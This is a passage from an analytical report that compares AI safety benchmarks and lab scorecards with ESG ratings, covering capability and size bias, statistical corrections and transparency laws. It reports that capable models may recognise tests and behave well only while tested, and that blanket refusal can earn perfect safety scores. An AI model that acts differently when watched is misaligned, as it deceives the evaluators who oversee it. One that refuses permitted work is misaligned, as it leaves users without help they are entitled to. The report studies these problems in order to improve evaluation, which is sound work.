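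The dashboard has the highest correlation with capability, although the Future of Life Institute, citing Ren and colleagues, tells its reviewers that these six tests have low correlations with it. Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation for MACHIAVELLI but did not test most of the others. MASK scores also correlated negatively with training compute. A third test measures calibration on very hard exam questions and may favour more capable models. If every model claims to be 90 percent sure, one that gets 10 percent right is off by 80 points and one that gets 50 percent right is off by 40. Combining tests that correlate with capability in opposite directions can produce almost any overall correlation.

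Individual models don't establish whether more capable models are safer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the dashboard's capability rankings and ninth on risk, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and was the safest.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes a positive correlation between trustworthiness, as measured by TrustLLM, and performance on ordinary tasks among 16 older models. Current models are hard to tell apart on TrustLLM, since seven of the eight in the Future of Life Institute's data score between 0.57 and 0.62.

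HELM Safety has a similar problem. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) already reported signs of saturation, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. Stanford's AIMS Lab now marks four of the five tests as saturated: *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*. Weaker performers still score noticeably lower. On HarmBench in May 2026, Mistral's model scored 0.47 and OpenAI's scored 0.99.

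The fifth test is BBQ, and some of its recent scores look like errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 and Mistral's model scored 0.14. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.33. An older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 0.96, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). HELM gives credit only for an exact match, so the most likely explanation is that the models answered in a format the scoring program didn't accept. Similarly, an ESG rater can give a company zero for a policy that it has but never published.

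The Future of Life Institute's averages of these scores are also inconsistent. Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves out BBQ, while the other models' averages include it. Including BBQ would lower Gemini's average to 0.70, behind xAI's Grok at 0.87 and DeepSeek's model at 0.80. Excluding it for every model would leave Gemini at 0.87, still behind Grok at 0.94 and DeepSeek's model at 0.89.

The four sets give moderately similar safety rankings. Their average rank correlation is 0.67 across eight models, but it falls to 0.49 without Mistral, which comes last on all four.

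### Scoring a model against what its capability predicts

One way to correct for capability is to fit a line through the safety and capability scores of many models, then score each model by its distance from the line. Suppose the line is

predicted safety = 30 + 0.6 × capability.

| Model | Capability | Safety score | Predicted safety | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 80 | 84 | −4 |
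| Medium | 60 | 72 | 66 | +6 |
| Small | 30 | 53 | 48 | +5 |

The large model has the best raw score but the worst adjusted score. If the benchmark partly tests reading comprehension, as BBQ seems to, the adjusted ranking is probably fairer.

Some gains in capability do make a model safer. If a benchmark tests whether a model gives correct drug doses, a patient is better off with a more capable model that scores higher, even if its score is lower than we would expect for its capability. The raw score is more useful to someone choosing a model, while the score adjusted for capability is more useful to someone judging the developer's work on safety. But if the developers with the most capable models also do the most safety work, the adjustment unfairly attributes some of the effect of that work to capability.

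Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink anyway as models improve. They also point out that the same gains make models more useful for building weapons, so overall risk need not fall. A very capable model could score much better on WMDP than expected for its capability and still know more about biological weapons than a weak model that scores worse than expected.

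Adjusting safety scores for capability also makes them noisier. If capability has a correlation of 0.8 with a safety score, capability accounts for 64 percent of the variation in that score, and the adjustment leaves 36 percent. Random error that made up 10 percent of the original variation then makes up 28 percent of what remains (0.10 ÷ 0.36).

Still, Wang and colleagues found large differences between developers after adjusting for capability. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half in how well they resisted jailbreaks. These estimates come from only a few models per company, but they suggest adjusted scores contain information about what developers do.

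Ren and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, which avoids the need to fit a line. However, a low correlation is not enough, since random scores would also have one.

### Refusing everything, failing at everything and spotting the test

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that most safety benchmarks count a refusal as a safe answer. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, even though it would be useless. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. XSTest is meant to detect these unnecessary refusals with questions such as how to "kill" a Docker process, an ordinary software task, but it is only one of HELM Safety's five tests. According to Scale Labs, benchmarks often test for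 excessive refusal separately from jailbreaks, so a developer can score well on one without being tested on the other.

Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Just over half of the records are unsafe, and the measure gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless one.

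Filters outside the model can have a similar effect. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench, gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores because the companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A filter is a real safeguard, so it makes sense to count it when rating the product. But the score doesn't measure the safety of the model behind the filter, and the benchmark doesn't test how many harmless requests the filter would block.

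A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each one they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, though it was one of the least capable. It may have refused many of the tasks, or it may have tried them and failed.

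The most capable models may score better on safety tests, because they are more likely to recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic's audit found Claude Opus 4.5 tended to recognise when it was being tested. ESG has a few similar cases, such as the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests, but factory staff usually can't tell which visitors are raters. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, safety scores could rise with capability while behaviour outside tests stays the same.

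Developers also choose which results to publish, as companies do in their sustainability reports. A survey that Kaiyom and colleagues cite counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, but developers and researchers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting BBQ's clear questions as a safety result, although BBQ's creators included them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Outside testing before release doesn't fully solve this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their own reports include about outside evaluators' findings. HELM and AIR-Bench avoid the problem because their creators run the tests and publish the results themselves.

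### Where capability differs from firm size

Capability, like firm size, affects many scores at once, and some of that effect comes from the scoring method rather than from safety. The BBQ and Brier results are the clearest examples, and they correspond to size bias in the earlier model of ESG scores.

Gregory found that larger companies scored higher with every ESG rater, but more capable models score higher on some safety benchmarks and lower on others. A scorecard's designers can therefore change whether capable models look safe or dangerous by choosing different tests. They could also choose a mix of tests that has no overall correlation with capability, which would hide the biases in the separate tests without removing them.

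Capability is also part of what makes a model dangerous. A larger company can do more harm, but raters can correct for size by measuring pollution per tonne of output. They can't make an equivalent correction for a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen, because that ability makes the model more dangerous regardless of its other capabilities.

Researchers who study models also have better evidence than those who study companies. They can give every model the same prompts, repeat the test, and compare models of different sizes from the same developer. Comparing within a developer removes many of the differences between developers, although models in one family can still differ in their training. On AgentHarm, safety scores in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family rose with size, from 0.42 for the smallest model to 0.51 and 0.60 for the larger ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, safety scores fell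 from 0.89 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.78 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues found that, across developers with enough models to compare, the link between capability and safety varied in direction and averaged close to zero.

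## Statistical corrections for size and noise

Researchers and raters have proposed several ways to remove size bias and noise from ESG scores. Each correction assumes something about why scores differ, and most need data from far more companies than AI scorecards cover.

### Comparing companies within size groups

The simplest correction is to compare each company only with others of similar size. Funken sorts companies each year into ten equal groups by total assets and calculates

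adjusted score = (score − average score in the size group) ÷ standard deviation in the size group.

Suppose companies with about $3 billion in assets average 38 points, those with about $30 billion average 49, and the standard deviation is 18 in both groups. A $3 billion company that scores 50 has an adjusted score of (50 − 38) ÷ 18 = 0.67. A $30 billion company that scores 55 has an adjusted score of 0.33, so the smaller company ranks higher after the adjustment.

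This is fair only if companies in every size group behave equally well on average. If larger companies behave better, the adjustment hides it.

*ESG as risk factor* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2024) corrects for size roughly, by splitting about 4,500 companies into two groups at the median market value. It then builds portfolios of highly and poorly rated companies in which the small and big groups have equal weight. This stops the highly rated portfolio from being mostly big companies, although companies within each group still differ a lot in size.

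Funken tested the size adjustment in two ways. The first was to repeat the count of controversies by score. In the original count, the top-scoring fifth of companies had 65 percent of the controversies. After Funken adjusted for size and reweighted the ten categories, the top fifth's share fell to a little over a quarter. That is still worse than random scores, which would give the top fifth about 20 percent.

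The second test used regressions. The table shows how much the odds of a strike or controversy in the following year change when a company's score is one standard deviation higher. A useful score should give negative numbers. Results in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Score | Strikes, all companies | Strikes, full coverage only | Controversies, all companies | Controversies, full coverage only |
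|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv's own | +46% | (+5%) | +33% | +21% |
| Adjusted for size | +40% | (+7%) | +38% | +24% |
| Categories reweighted | +13% | −13% | +5% | (−2%) |
| Both | (+8%) | −12% | +12% | (+2%) |

Adjusting for size slightly weakened the link between high scores and strikes but strengthened the link between high scores and controversies. Among companies with at least one controversy, a higher size-adjusted score was also associated with more controversies, though the result was only weakly significant. Reweighting the categories helped more, but Funken gave more weight to those that had predicted smaller company-specific swings in share prices, so the improvement has little to do with size.

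These regressions are a weak test of the size adjustment because they already control for total assets, which leaves little for the adjustment to remove. The controversy models also differ in whether they control for country and year, so the rise from 33 to 38 percent may not come from the size adjustment at all.

Nine AI companies cannot fill ten size groups, and using fewer groups doesn't help much. In a group of two, the formula always gives +0.71 to the higher scorer and −0.71 to the lower one, whether they are 1 point apart or 50. With three groups of three, based on the size of the AI business, Z.ai would get 1.12 and Anthropic 1.05. Z.ai would come out ahead, despite a published score of 0.88 to Anthropic's 2.66, because it would be compared with lower-scoring companies.

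Averages of small groups are also unreliable. Refinitiv scored 9,681 companies for 2020, or about 970 per group. With a standard deviation of 18 points, chance would typically move the average of a group that size by about 0.6 points, and the average of a group of three by about 10 points.

### Subtracting the size effect

Instead of forming groups, a researcher can fit a line through the scores and subtract the part that size predicts:

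adjusted score = score − slope × (log size − average log size).

Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel proposed a correction factor for investors who use Refinitiv's scores. With their slope, the formula above would subtract about 13 points from the score of a company ten times the typical size. Mirova argues that Refinitiv should apply the correction itself instead of leaving it to clients.

*ESG scores and beyond (Part 1)* (Ratsimiveh, Hubert and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the effects of size, business activity and country from FTSE Russell's scores for about 4,700 companies. It removes all three together because they overlap. If large companies are concentrated in certain countries, for example, removing size and country separately could subtract some of the same points twice. The paper calls the part of a score predicted by these three factors "explained" and the remainder "residual".

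Ratsimiveh and colleagues argue that this loses no information, since investors can still see both parts. But an investor who ranks companies by the residual alone ignores the explained part, which they consider part of a company's ESG performance. They think large companies face more pressure and therefore do more as well as disclose more.

Subtracting the size effect improves a comparison only if better conduct explains less than half of that effect. Suppose a company scores 6 points higher than one a tenth of its size, and better conduct explains a share q of that gap. The larger company then deserves a lead of 6q points. The raw scores overstate its lead by 6(1 − q) points. The adjusted scores show no lead, so they understate it by 6q points, which is the smaller error only if q is below one-half. If q is two-thirds, the larger company deserves a 4-point lead, so the raw gap is 2 points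 too wide and the adjusted gap is 4 points too narrow.

The ideal correction would subtract only the share 1 − q of the slope, but the regressions can't estimate q. Someone with no idea what q is could subtract half of the slope as a compromise. The error would be at most 3 points, as long as larger companies don't behave worse than smaller ones.

An investor can also correct for size when building a portfolio, without changing the scores. Ratsimiveh and colleagues point out that an index can restore the weight of small companies. A fund that picks a limited number of stocks can't easily do this, because small companies with low scores are never selected.

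For AI companies, the fitted line is too uncertain to correct scores for size. In the next table, we number the small, medium and large size bands 1, 2 and 3, fit a line to the AI Safety Index scores and rank companies by their distance from it.

| Company | Published rank | Rank after adjusting for the whole company's size | Rank after adjusting for the AI business's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
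| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| xAI | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Google DeepMind comes third or seventh depending on which measure of size we use, and both are defensible. DeepSeek, which got an F in governance, rises to fourth in the last column because the other small AI businesses also score badly, so its higher rank isn't evidence of how careful DeepSeek is.

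A line through dozens of AI models is more reliable, but adjusting for capability can also remove real safety, for the same reason.

### Showing what is missing

Much of the size bias in Refinitiv's scores comes from how it treats missing data, so another approach is to correct for the gaps themselves. Funken kept only companies with full coverage, meaning those that had disclosed enough to get a score in every category. In the strikes column of the earlier table, this reduced the link with high scores from 46 percent to 5 percent, while the size adjustment reduced it only to 40 percent.

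However, the restriction also changes which companies are in the sample. In the controversy regressions, it cut the sample from 35,608 company-years to 10,291. Small companies leave more gaps, so many of the lost company-years probably belong to the companies the correction is meant to help. Some companies that really had no policies also drop out, because Refinitiv gives them zeros too. The problem still affects the remaining scores, because they are ranks in a list that includes the companies with gaps.

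A rater can instead keep every company and publish its coverage beside its score. It could also publish a range. The bottom of the range assumes that the company fails every missing item, and the top assumes that it meets every one:

lowest score = items met ÷ all items

highest score = (items met + items missing) ÷ all items.

Birch, the small company in the earlier example, reported on 10 of 20 items and met 8 of them, so its score could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Alder reported on everything and scores exactly 80 percent. That falls within Birch's range, so the data don't show which company is better. Unlike the other corrections, this one needs no assumption about why the data are missing.

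*The pitfalls of (non-definitive) Environmental, Social, and Governance scoring methodology* warns that publishing ESG information for the first time can make a company look more sustainable when nothing has changed. Reporting a range would also help with this problem. Suppose Birch reports on five more items and meets four of them. If missing items count as zero, its score jumps from 40 to 60. Its range only narrows, from 40–90 to 60–85, which shows that Birch may not have changed.

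Publishing coverage works as well for nine companies as for 9,000. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators for nine companies, and it could label each of the 333 combinations as evidence of good practice, evidence of poor practice, or no evidence. DeepSeek scored 0.47 overall, with an F in governance, one of six equally weighted domains. If the reviewers had known nothing about its governance, its true score could be from 0.47 to 1.19 (0.47 + 4.3/6). That range includes the published scores of xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

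Grading only companies with full coverage would be a bad idea for AI safety scorecards. If the institute graded only the five companies that answered its survey, xAI and Alibaba Cloud would avoid poor grades by staying silent. Coverage is also an imperfect measure because a company can raise it with vague or false answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index needs little correction because it is meant to measure disclosure.

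### Weighting incidents by size

The corrections described so far lower large companies' scores, but a correction for controversies raises them. LSEG, for example, gives an incident two-thirds weight at a mid-sized company and one-third at a large one.

A weight of one-third is right if an equally careful large company would have three times as many recorded incidents as a small one. The true gap may be wider. In Funken's regressions, a company with ten times the assets of an otherwise similar one has about seven times the odds of a controversy in the following year. But part of that difference may come from worse conduct, which should not be discounted. Using only three weights also makes the correction uneven. An incident counts half as much at a company worth 10.1 billion as at one worth 9.9 billion, but the same at companies worth 10 billion and 1 trillion.

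Dividing incidents by size removes the jumps but can overcorrect. Suppose one company has 100 times as many employees as another and 10 times as many recorded incidents. The larger company looks ten times worse by count but ten times better per employee. If incidents at equally careful companies rise with the square root of size, the two are equally careful. A rater could estimate the right exponent from data on thousands of companies, but it would still have to assume that conduct doesn't vary with size.

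Weighting also can't correct for an entry that shouldn't be counted. Funken describes a controversy that Refinitiv recorded against Facebook in 2019 over a fine in Brazil for withholding WhatsApp data from a drug-trafficking investigation. Someone who cares about privacy might count the refusal in Facebook's favour.

LSEG's newer scores avoid some of these problems by separating the two kinds of evidence. Dodsworth and colleagues explain that the main score covers how a company manages its risks, while controversies count only toward a separate "Plus" score. Investors can then decide how much to trust the incident data.

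A possible equivalent for AI is incidents per user, which works for everyday harms if the rater defines a user the same way for every company. A chatbot with a billion users will give more people harmful advice than an equally safe one with a million users, so a rate is fairer than a count.

That is difficult in practice. Some developers sell mainly to businesses, whose customers may not know which model they are using. Others let anyone download their models, so nobody knows how many people use them. Conversations would be a better unit than people, because one person may ask a single question a month while another runs agents all day. But outsiders rarely know how many conversations a model has.

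The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic found three break-ins in its first search, a rate of one in 47,000 transcripts. A wider search brought the total to four, a rate of one in 120 million. The two searches covered different kinds of transcripts, and neither rate can be compared with that of a company that never searched.

Incidents per user makes no sense as a measure of catastrophic risk. If thieves steal a model that can help build biological weapons, the danger to the public doesn't depend on how many users the model had. Dividing by users would make the theft look 100 times less serious at a company with a billion users than at one with 10 million. Raters should report such incidents separately and not discount them for company size.

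### Using one rater to correct another

The last correction deals with noise, the random error in a rater's score. Noise makes it harder to see how conduct relates to anything else, such as injuries or profits. Suppose each rater's score is

score = conduct + the rater's own error.

A regression of some outcome on this score finds only part of the true effect of conduct:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of conduct ÷ (variance of conduct + variance of error).

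Suppose a rater's score is a firm's conduct plus random error, each with a variance of 100, and each extra point of conduct prevents 0.2 injuries per thousand workers. If two raters' errors are independent, their scores share only the variance from conduct, so the correlation between them is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. A regression of injuries on either rater's score would give an estimate of 0.1 injuries prevented per point, half the true effect, because half of the score's variance is error.

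The second rater's scores can recover the other half of the effect. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. The covariance between injuries and the second rater's score is −0.2 × 100 = −20, and the covariance between the two raters' scores is 100. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.2, the true effect. The errors drop out because the two raters' errors are unrelated. Averaging the two raters' scores would recover only two-thirds of the effect, because it only halves the error variance.

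*ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to seven raters' scores for 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020. It predicted one rater's scores from the others', then related the predicted scores to later stock returns. The correction raised the estimated effect of ESG performance by a median factor of 2.1. For measures of profitability, the median factor was 1.9.

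They estimate that noise makes up between 24 and 98.5 percent of the variation in a rater's scores, depending on the rater. The correction can also change which companies an investor would choose. When they used it to re-rank MSCI's rated companies, only 46 percent of those in the lowest fifth stayed there.

The method depends on raters making independent errors. With at least three raters, Berg and colleagues could partly test this. If the errors are independent, correcting one rater's scores with any of the others should give the same answer, apart from chance. When the answers disagreed, they dropped raters until the rest were consistent. In the stock-return regressions, they usually had to drop Moody's, and they think correlated errors are the most likely reason for such failures. Raters could make the same errors because they use the same data or fill gaps in the same way.

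Size bias is also an error that raters share. Berg and colleagues hold market value constant, which should remove much of this bias from their estimates. They also doubt that size drives the errors, because other research found that company characteristics explain little of the disagreement between raters. But that finding is weak evidence against size bias, since an error that all raters share doesn't make them disagree.

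The table shows how much of the true effect each method recovers if some of each rater's error of 100 comes from the same misleading company documents, and this shared error is unrelated to injuries.

| Share of error variance that both raters have in common | Correlation between raters | Effect found by an ordinary regression | Effect found after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
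| Half | 0.75 | 50% | 67% |
| All | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

The more error the raters share, the more closely they agree and the less the correction achieves. The consistency test can miss this, because if every rater makes the same error, each one gives the same wrong answer. Berg and colleagues consider exactly matching errors an unlikely special case, which is reasonable for seven commercial raters with different methods and data sources.

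The assumption that errors are independent is less reasonable for lab scorecards, which are mostly based on the same company documents and sometimes share indicators. If their errors were independent, their average correlation of 0.85 would suggest that only about 15 percent of the variation in scores is noise. But the scorecards could agree just as closely if they were all wrong about the same companies.

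The method also needs a larger sample and a good outcome to put in the regression, and AI scorecards have neither. Only five companies have grades on all four scorecards compared earlier. Most leading AI developers weren't listed on a stock market when the scorecards graded them, so they had no stock returns to use, and nobody can measure how much each has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. A second rater with different evidence, such as inspectors with access to internal records, would make the errors more independent but wouldn't add companies or supply an outcome.

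The method is more promising for AI models. A tester could randomly split a benchmark's prompts into two halves and treat each half as a rater. Errors from the choice of prompts would then be independent. The method would not remove errors that affect both halves, such as those caused by an AI judge misreading refusals or a model recognising the test.

*The Signal in the Noise*, an article by Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) in a policy journal, argues that investors shouldn't abandon ESG ratings just because they are noisy. They estimate that noise accounts for more than 60 percent of the scores, but the rest still contains useful information. The same may be true of lab scorecards, although correcting for noise can't show how much of the scorecards' agreement is information and how much is shared error.

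### Which corrections work for AI

| Correction | Main assumption | AI companies | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare within size groups | Groups behave equally well on average | Does not carry over, too few companies | In part, with dozens of models grouped by capability |
| Subtract a fitted size effect | Conduct doesn't improve with size | Does not carry over, ranks depend on the choice of size measure | In part, but can remove real safety |
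| Keep only full coverage | Gaps are unrelated to conduct | Does not carry over, rewards silence | Carries over if the tester can run every test |
| Publish coverage or a range | None about why data are missing | Carries over | Carries over |
| Weight incidents by size or users | Equally careful companies' incidents rise with size at a known rate | In part, for everyday harms only | Not needed when every model gets the same prompts |
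| Correct one rater with another | Raters' errors are independent | Does not carry over, shared evidence and no outcome to test | In part, by splitting the prompts |

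## Rules on what companies disclose and how raters work

Statistical corrections can only estimate the size bias in ratings, but a law requiring every company to report the same facts could remove much of it. Rules can also require raters to explain how they treat those facts, and evaluators can collect evidence that companies don't publish.

### What compulsory reporting changed

Researchers have mostly measured how reporting laws affect rater disagreement, misleading claims and share trading, so the evidence on the size effect is indirect.

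Christensen and colleagues compared the change at companies affected by a disclosure mandate with the change over the same years at companies elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. After a mandate, Bloomberg disclosure scores rose by 1.4 points out of 100 more at affected companies than elsewhere, and disagreement between raters rose by 0.43 points more, or 3.5 percent of its average. Disclosure was already rising by about 1.4 points a year, so a mandate added about as much as one year of the existing trend. The estimate for disagreement is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Most of these companies were large and many probably reported already, so a mandate might have a much larger effect at small companies.

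Making companies report in the same format may matter more than making them disclose more information. *Quantitative ESG disclosure and divergence of ESG ratings* (Liu, 2022) cites a count in which 50 large companies used more than 20 different measures of employee health and safety. If one company reports a single fatal accident and another reports an injury rate of 5 percent, raters have to guess which is safer.

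Liu compared six raters' ESG ratings of Chinese companies from 2014 to 2020, covering 4,966 company-years. In general, raters disagreed more about companies that published more numbers. For companies also listed in Hong Kong, this relationship reversed after a standard reporting guide began to apply to them in July 2020 (the coefficient went from 0.09 to −0.06). This supports standard formats, but the guide affected only one year of the sample.

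Compulsory reporting can also expose large companies to more criticism. Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, followed 7,939 companies in 53 countries. After reporting became compulsory, a company's chance of being caught making a misleading ESG claim rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a base of 3.9 percent. The increase was concentrated among larger companies and those that financial analysts follow.

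Companies may have started to mislead people more, or outsiders may have got better at catching them. Akyildirim and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the increase was larger in countries with freer media and more active civil society, where misleading people is riskier. The increase also appeared among companies that had published reports before the mandate. If they are right, a mandate reduces the advantage large companies get from disclosure, but also adds to the controversies that bias ratings against them.

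*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosure mandates made shares easier to trade, especially at companies investors had known little about. Investors often know little about small companies, so mandates probably do produce new information about some of them, though easier trading doesn't show that the information is accurate.

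The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure rules change companies' conduct. Horstmann (2025) found that Refinitiv's ESG scores rose significantly after the European Union adopted a reporting directive in 2014. De Villiers et al. (2024) found that companies' social and environmental performance did not improve after the directive took effect in 2017, compared with either earlier years or American companies. If both are right, the directive raised scores without changing conduct, as we would expect when a rater gives zero for missing data. However, Akyildirim and colleagues cite two studies in which mandates led companies to cut carbon emissions or do more for society.

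### How a reporting threshold creates a size effect

The 2014 directive applied to large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Exempting smaller companies makes sense because reporting costs them more relative to their revenue, but it also creates a gap in disclosure between companies just above the threshold and those just below it.

Suppose three companies each meet 80 percent of a rater's indicators, and the rater gives a zero for any indicator a company does not report. A law then requires companies with more than 500 employees to report on 90 percent of the indicators.

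| Employees | Coverage before the law | Score before | Coverage after the law | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 24 | 30% | 24 |
| 600 | 50% | 40 | 90% | 72 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 72 | 90% | 72 |

The law removes the 32-point gap between the two larger companies but triples the gap between the two smaller ones, from 16 points to 48. A study of companies with more than 500 employees would find that the size effect had disappeared, while a study that included smaller companies could find that it had grown.

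In 2026 the EU narrowed its newer reporting directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. This saves mid-sized companies money, but the disclosure gap between companies that must report and those that don't have to now falls at a size where raters cover more companies.

Reporting thresholds also let researchers measure size bias. Companies with 480 and 520 employees should behave about equally well, so a jump in scores at 500 would come mostly from disclosure. This avoids the main problem with regressions on size. The comparison would fail if companies stayed at 499 employees to avoid reporting, or if having to report quickly improved their conduct. The result would also apply only to companies near the threshold.

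### Transparency laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first is training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The second, which triggers most of the duties, is annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a computing threshold but no revenue threshold.

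| Law | Who it covers | What they must publish | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra safety duties above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of training data | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A report on each new model and, above the revenue threshold, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
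| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Much the same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Much the same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

The EU's rules produce less public evidence than their low threshold suggests. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish summaries only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. A scorecard that relies on public documents may therefore miss much of what a company has told the regulator.

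The American laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are far above the $500 million threshold whatever they earn from AI. A start-up below the threshold doesn't have to publish a safety framework, even if its model is just as capable. A well-funded developer with no product or revenue could train a very powerful model and have to disclose almost nothing to the public. Scores based on safety frameworks would then rise with company size partly because of the law.

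Few developers are close to the thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which formally includes Chinese and European companies, but it is unclear whether a state could make a company in Hangzhou comply.

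The penalties matter more to smaller developers. In New York and Illinois, fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold, but about 0.0015 percent for Anthropic. A leading developer that wanted to keep something secret could easily afford the fine, although it might care more about the publicity.

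The disclosures also cover only some kinds of safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk by events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves may do great damage without appearing in a catastrophic risk assessment.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. The auditor checks whether the company substantially complies with the law and its own framework, and the company must provide unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Scorecards based on written policies do not check compliance in this way.

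However, the company hires its own auditor. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that auditors must be free of financial conflicts, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The state laws may not last in their present form, though. President Trump warned states against regulating AI, and about six months later Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that Illinois and other states were going ahead anyway.

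The Future of Life Institute already shows its reviewers which provisions of these laws relate to each domain of the AI Safety Index, and lets them decide how much compliance should count. Once the law requires a framework, having one is weak evidence that a company is unusually careful, so reviewers should look at what the framework commits the company to do.

### Rules for ESG raters

The EU's regulation on ESG ratings has applied since July 2, 2026. Raters that operate in the EU need authorisation or recognition from the European Securities and Markets Authority, with lighter rules for small ones. Raters must publish information about their methods, data sources and use of estimates. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one, they must publish the weights.

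The regulation also restricts what else a rater may sell. For example, the legal entity that issues ratings can't also advise companies on improving them. Raters must disclose and manage conflicts of interest. The regulation doesn't prescribe how to score a company, so a rater may still give zero for missing data if it explains this.

Britain is a couple of years behind. In December 2025, its Financial Conduct Authority proposed rules on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest, and the regime is due to start in June 2028.

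It is too early to say whether such rules make ratings more accurate, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. *Companies' ESG performance under soft and hard regulation environment* compares rater disagreement in five countries. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, disagreement was lowest in Japan (48) and highest in China (82), with the United States at 72. Japan has a voluntary code of conduct for raters, and Mirova takes its low disagreement as a sign that overseeing raters matters more than making companies report.

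Germany would be a useful test, because its companies had to report but its raters had little oversight. Mirova puts Germany in the high-disagreement group with the United States and China, but the study's own abstract puts it in the low-disagreement group. Five countries are also too few to separate the effect of Japan's code from the effects of other differences between Japan and the rest. Raters could also agree more without being less biased towards large companies.

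### When a rater's owner has other customers

There is good evidence that commercial relationships affect ESG ratings. In 2019 two credit rating companies bought ESG raters: Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ratings business. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) compared companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings with companies that didn't. After the purchases, the paying clients got higher ESG ratings. The effect was larger for clients with closer business ties, and the inflated ratings were worse at predicting later ESG news.

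*The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2022) found that companies got higher ratings when they shared a major shareholder with the rater.

Both problems could add to size bias. Companies pay for credit ratings mainly when they issue bonds, which large companies do more often. If a rater favours its owner's clients, it will tend to favour large companies, even if nobody intends to. A regression of ratings on size would count this favouritism as part of the size effect, and controlling for disclosure wouldn't remove it.

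Putting credit ratings and ESG ratings in separate legal entities may not remove the conflict of interest, because Moody's and S&P can still profit from a client's goodwill through another subsidiary. Disclosing commercial ties at least lets researchers check whether clients get better scores.

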